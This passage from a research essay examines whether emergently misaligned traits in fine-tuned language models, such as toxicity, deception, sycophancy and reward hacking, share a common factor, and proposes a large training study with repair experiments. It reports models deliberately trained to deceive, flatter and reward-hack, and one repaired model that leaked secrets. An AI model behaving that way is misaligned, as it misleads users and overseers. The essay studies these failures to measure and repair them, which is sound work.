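In a draft on the forum LessWrong, an author signing as Hunter reaches the opposite conclusion about shared directions. Hunter compares six directions from copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions from two independently trained medical copies had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and those from the financial and sports copies had a similarity of 0.75. But the average medical direction was at 100.2° to the average direction from two other copies, one trained on profanity and one on malicious answers. Since 90° would mean no overlap, Hunter infers that the two average directions are independent mechanisms.

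The draft's steering experiments make that inference doubtful. Directions from the profanity and malicious copies were 57–64% effective at steering the medical, financial and sports models, while directions from those models were only 12–15% effective at steering the profanity and malicious copies. A direction can evidently have a considerable effect on models whose own misalignment direction is nearly at right angles to it. The evidence is also thin, with one starting model and one run per copy. Elsewhere, the draft describes a dominant component that the directions share.

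Two directions in a model's activations can be at right angles (a cosine of zero) and still have the same effect on a trait. Suppose toxicity rises with the sum of two numbers in the activations. One direction increases only the first number, and another increases only the second by the same amount. Both raise toxicity equally, so an analyst would count two mechanisms from the directions but only one from their effects.

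Nearly parallel directions can be just as misleading, because they can still affect traits differently. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.90, each has a component of length 0.44 perpendicular to the other. If toxicity depends mainly on the part they share and deception on the perpendicular parts, the two directions can have similar effects on toxicity but quite different effects on deception.

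A high cosine may also come from drift shared by all the trained copies. Hunter and colleagues compared the activation changes in 24 copies of an earlier Qwen model, each trained on a different trait, and found that all 276 pairs had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84. About half of each direction's length lay along a single axis shared by all the copies. This axis alone would give an average pair a cosine of about 0.27, even if the rest of the two directions were unrelated. After the researchers removed it, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs.

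Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training examples partly determine how widely a change spreads. They reconstructed much of the change in a model's activations on test prompts from a few directions taken from the changes on training prompts. One explanation they consider is that a model cannot learn when not to generalise if its training examples lack variety. If so, the number of shared directions would partly depend on how varied the data is, and training on more varied data might separate traits that changed together under uniform data.

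Steering experiments need controls even when the steering works. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied four families of small models trained on insecure code. Within a model, the direction associated with misalignment had effects that control directions lacked. Directions translated from one model to another changed behaviour in 6 of 12 tests, but the effects were not specific to the misalignment direction. A transferred direction that changes behaviour is therefore not enough to show that two models share a cause of misalignment. Researchers also have to transfer unrelated directions of the same size and compare how each affects every trait.

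## A study design that could separate traits from facets

None of the studies described so far has all the controls needed to separate traits from facets. EMERGE trained eight starting models on the same datasets, but most of those datasets targeted a subject, not a trait. Hunter and colleagues targeted one trait at a time, but two of their three models were versions of the same model. Both studies trained each combination of model and target only once. The design proposed here combines the two layouts and adds repeated seeds, scoring methods that differ from one another, and a repair stage. Its numbers are illustrative, and researchers should check them by simulation before training any models.

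### Models, datasets and scores

The researchers choose four pairs of traits in advance and measure all eight traits: toxicity and anti-human sentiment; dangerous advice and help with crime; deception and sycophancy; and hallucination and carelessness. Four pairs are enough to test whether a general factor fits, but with only two traits per pair, the researchers can't tell which trait depends more on what the two share.

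The six starting models come from different developers, and fine-tuning must be able to change them. In EMERGE, fine-tuning hardly changed Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that its hybrid architecture is the reason, because their fine-tuning reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Hunter and colleagues found that one pass through the training data had no measurable effect on Nemotron, so they used three passes. A small pilot could find how much training each model needs. Researchers should choose that amount by the target trait alone, because choosing it by the spillover to other traits would bias the result. They should also save copies of the model at several points in each run, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that models master the training task before they become broadly misaligned.

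The study needs to control for the task in the training data, because the task also affects how misalignment spreads. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising, and trained a copy of the model on each of the twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. If the deception data consisted of advice and the toxicity data of summaries, their spillover could differ because of the task rather than the trait. Every trait therefore gets one advice dataset and one critique dataset, and the test prompts cover both tasks.

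Each task has one set of user prompts for all eight traits, and each trait has its own kind of bad answer. Every prompt has to allow all eight kinds, for example by including a checkable fact and one of the user's opinions. One set of good answers per task can then serve as the benign control for every trait. Good and bad answers should have similar lengths. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that misalignment and recovery from it are both highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. What looked like rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for response length.

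| Part of the study | Calculation | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raising one trait | 6 starting models × 16 datasets × 3 seeds | 288 |
| Benign controls | 6 starting models × 2 tasks × 3 seeds | 36 |
| Broadly misaligned copies to repair | 3 starting models × 3 seeds | 9 |
| Repairing one trait | 9 copies × 8 traits | 72 |
| Repair controls | 9 copies × 1 harmless dataset | 9 |
| Total | | 414 |

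Each copy gets 32 scores, one for each combination of eight traits, two methods and two sets of prompts. In one method, the copy answers freely, and two judges from different companies score the answers one trait at a time. In the other, the copy chooses between prewritten answers, which requires no judge. The prompt sets come from different sources and share no templates. Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more room for a coherent misaligned answer produced higher rates of misalignment, so researchers should match the two sets on how much room they leave.

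With 80 prompts per set and three answers to each, reliability would be 0.94 under the variances assumed earlier. Each copy would produce 3,840 free answers, for a total of about 1.6 million, roughly a quarter of what EMERGE generated for its copies and controls. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, each training run took about 30 minutes on one H200 graphics processor for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 414 runs would take 207 processor-hours, though larger models would need far more.

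Averaging over three seeds makes the tests more precise. In the noisier version of the earlier rank-one example, where single runs could not rule out one factor, it would lower the standard error of the difference from 0.055 to 0.032 and make one factor unlikely.

### What each structure predicts

| Outcome | One factor | Correlated factors | General plus specific factors | No common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
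| Rank of the spillover table | One | One for each factor that the datasets move separately | Above one, unless each specific factor affects a single trait | Usually several |
| Order reversals within a starting model | None beyond noise | Between traits from different groups | Between traits with different specific factors | Between many pairs of traits |
| Held-out prediction | A general score is enough | Scores from the same group improve the forecast | The general score always helps, and specific scores add to it | Related traits improve the forecast, and the general score changes with the traits in it |
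| Repairing one trait | The others fall in fixed proportions | Traits in the same group fall most | All fall somewhat, and traits with a shared specific factor fall further | Only traits that overlap with the repaired one, or respond to it, fall |
| Stability across judges | The same factor | The same groups | The same general and specific factors | The same correlations |

Some of these predictions overlap. If each specific factor affects only one trait, leaving out the trained trait removes that factor from the spillover table, and the table has rank one even though the traits are partly separate. The table also has rank one if there is no common cause but every trait influences every other equally. All four structures predict stability across judges, so stability can't distinguish between them, but it helps to distinguish them from a factor that the scoring created.

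### Held-out prediction

Held-out prediction tests whether a general score contains everything useful about traits that were not used to compute it. The analyst computes the general score from one trait in each pair (toxicity, dangerous advice, deception and hallucination). The analyst then works out how best to predict the other four traits from that score in copies of five starting models, and uses the result to predict them in copies of the sixth. The analyst repeats this until each starting model has been held out once.

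A second forecast uses the four scores separately, so toxicity can count for more in forecasting anti-human sentiment. If there is one factor, the second forecast should be no better than the first. Before either forecast, the analyst subtracts each starting model's average so that differences in general susceptibility don't inflate the results.

Suppose traits correlate at 0.8 within pairs and 0.6 between pairs. The general score then explains 60% of the variance in each held-out trait, and the separate scores explain 68%. If noise lowered the correlations to 0.3 and 0.225, the general score would explain 14.2% and the separate scores 14.7%, a difference that would be very hard to detect.

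A trait might also have reliable variation that it shares with no other trait. Such a score wouldn't improve forecasts of the others, but it should forecast a second measurement of the same trait in new copies. The analyst therefore compares two deception scores that come from different methods and different prompt sets. The share of deception's reliable variation that the general factor explains is approximately

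general share = (r₁ × r₂) / r₁₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the general score's correlations with the two deception scores, and r₁₂ is the correlation between those two scores. For this calculation, the general score must leave deception out. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.6 and r₁₂ is 0.7, the share is 0.36/0.7, or 51%. This is slightly too low if the general score is itself imperfect. If only 90% of its variance reflects the general factor, the corrected share is 57%.

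### Selective repair

In selective repair, researchers train one trait out of a broadly misaligned copy of the model and check whether the others change. Recent experiments have done parts of this, and their results support different conclusions.

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) provide the clearest case of a change that did not spread. They trained three Qwen models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy direction to the activations. The added direction supplied some of the sycophancy, so the weights had less of it to learn. Once the researchers removed the direction, sycophancy was 43 percentage points lower in the smallest model and 53.5 points lower in the largest than after ordinary training on the same answers. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 7.1 points in the smallest model and rose by only 1.7 in the largest. Some random directions did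 as well or better on refusal.

The result differed when the harmful requests came with praise, trust or disappointment meant to make the model comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had lowered refusal of these requests by 8 to 28 points, and selected versions of the treatment raised it again by 15 to 26 points. The apparent link between sycophancy and refusal therefore depends on whether the prompts encourage the model to please someone. This evidence is preliminary because Wang, Zou and Wu used one seed and some of the recipes were exploratory. They also prevented a trait from developing, which may differ from removing one that already exists.

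*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering a broadly misaligned Llama model towards honesty only partly reversed its misalignment. Training on risky financial advice had lowered the model's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Two steering methods raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, above its original level, but lowered the misaligned rate only to 24.2% and 20.8%. A general factor plus something specific to honesty would explain this, but so would a single factor if the steering also acted on honesty directly.

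Other repairs generalised to almost everything. Askin and colleagues retrained each misaligned copy on good answers from each of their twelve combinations, and most of these repairs brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. They measured one overall rate, so a surviving trait could have gone unnoticed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that repair reduced every kind of misbehaviour they measured, but a model repaired with correct health advice still wrote insecure code more often than one repaired with secure code. Good data from another subject may mostly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, without undoing the original training.

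The same treatment can even reduce one failure and worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train a model to answer consistently across samples or rewordings, using 108 models that each had one deliberately induced failure. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. A single factor could hardly explain this pattern if it appeared within the same models. But the study scored each model only on its own induced failure, so the difference could come from how the failures were induced.

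Repairs can also have side effects that look like a general improvement. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter models to give the same honest answers under pressure that they gave without it. In one model, deception under pressure fell from 66.6% to 0.7%. But the model also began to ignore its instructions, and it kept only 2 of 30 secrets, down from 27. If the tests for several traits all rely on instructions that push the model to misbehave, a model that ignores instructions will improve on all of them at once. Tang and Khanna mostly avoided this side effect by training the model to acknowledge the pressure before declining to give in, and to follow harmless instructions. This version kept 28 secrets and cut deception to 1.0%.

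None of these experiments removed one trait and then scored a full set of others. The proposed repair stage would do this, starting with copies trained on bad medical advice, which tends to raise many traits. For each repair, researchers would collect answers in which the copy shows only the target trait, edit that trait out while keeping the length the same, and train the copy on the edited answers. As a control, they would separately train each copy on unrelated harmless answers, because ordinary good data might reduce every trait. They would compare the other traits when the target has fallen by half, before general recovery hides any differences, and check that the copy still follows harmless instructions and keeps secrets.

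If repairing one trait improves only that trait, a single factor could still underlie them all. Tang and Khanna restored most of the deception with ten training steps, even on questions they had not used before, so their repair may have masked the cause instead of removing it. But if repairing deception lowers sycophancy but not toxicity, and repairing toxicity lowers anti-human sentiment but not deception, a single factor can't easily explain both results.

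### Decision rules

Researchers should publish their rules before they see any spillover, starting with a rule for failed runs. Hunter and colleagues dropped runs that barely changed the intended trait, but these failures were not random. Under supervised fine-tuning, the same four traits, including agreeableness and caring about the user, failed in both Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron. Dropping such runs removes the rows for particular traits from the spillover table. If more than a quarter of a trait's runs fail, researchers should increase the dose for all of that trait's runs or exclude the trait as a training target.

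Within one starting model, the eight advice datasets form 28 pairs, and each pair leaves 15 pairs of untrained traits to compare, making 420 comparisons. Some of these will show order reversals by chance, so researchers should look for reversals with the advice datasets and count only those that recur with the critique datasets, under both scoring methods.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| In at least four of six starting models, the spillover table has a second dimension larger than seed noise produces, and at least one order reversal recurs | Reject one factor |
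| One factor is rejected, and no general factor fits the correlations between pairs | Prefer correlated factors |
| One factor is rejected, a general factor fits, and it stays nearly the same when any one trait is dropped | Prefer general plus specific factors |
| One factor is rejected, and the general factor changes greatly with the traits included | Keep "no common cause" open |
| One factor survives, and the separate scores improve forecasts by less than two factors correlated at 0.9 would | Treat the traits as one factor in practice |
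| One factor survives, but in simulations the study would miss two factors correlated at 0.75 more than 20% of the time | Undecided |
| Judged answers and prewritten choices support different structures | Undecided |
| The rank test and the order reversals disagree | Undecided |

A separate rule classifies individual traits. If the 95% interval for a trait's general share lies entirely above 50%, the trait is a facet. If the interval lies entirely below 50%, the trait needs its own score. If the interval includes 50%, the trait stays unclassified, which can happen even when the overall structure is clear, because some traits are harder to measure than others.

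### Cheaper designs

The table ranks smaller studies by how much they could still rule out, starting with the most informative.

| Design | New training runs | What it could rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One starting model with all 18 datasets and three seeds | 54 | One factor within that model | Whether other models have the same structure |
| Two more seeds for one EMERGE starting model | 26 | Training luck as the cause of its order reversals | Whether more varied data would separate other traits |
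| Ten existing repairs on one model, with controls and three seeds | 33 | The idea that repairing any failure repairs them all | Whether a narrow repair only masks the cause |
| System prompts that induce each trait | 0 | Fixed proportions between traits under instruction | Whether fine-tuning has the same effect |
| Existing scores, with a different judge for each trait | 0 | One judge's halo as the source of the correlations | What causes the traits |

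The 54-run study is the best value, because differences between starting models can't affect it and it allows every main test except forecasts for a new starting model. The repair study could use methods from Chen and colleagues, who had AI agents develop repairs for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each repair targeted one failure in one small model. Applying each repair separately to the same model and scoring all ten failures each time would produce a ten-by-ten table of repairs and failures. Chen and colleagues also found that a repair tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, so each failure needs several benchmarks.

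### When one factor and several become indistinguishable

Even the full design could not separate one factor from two that are almost perfectly correlated. In the held-out example, where traits in the same pair correlate at 0.8, the advantage of separate scores shrinks quickly as the factors behind the pairs become more correlated.

| Correlation between factors | Variance explained by the general score | Variance explained by separate scores |
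|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60.4% | 67.9% |
| 0.90 | 69.3% | 71.0% |
| 0.95 | 72.3% | 72.8% |

A difference of half a percentage point is too small to detect reliably with six starting models, no matter how many seeds each has. Datasets that change both factors together would hide even a larger difference.

A difference this small doesn't matter for many decisions. If hostility and unreliability correlate at 0.95, a company can predict a model's unreliability from its hostility to within about 0.31 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.75, the error is 0.66 standard deviations. A company that only wants to reject the worst tenth of its fine-tuned copies would make nearly the same choices with one score as with two at a correlation of 0.95, but not at 0.75.

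The difference between a trait and a facet still matters when a few exceptions to what a general score predicts could be disastrous. For this reason, a company should score help with weapons separately even if the general score predicts it well. The difference also matters when a developer changes the training data, since a correlation of 0.95 across sixteen datasets may not hold for a seventeenth.
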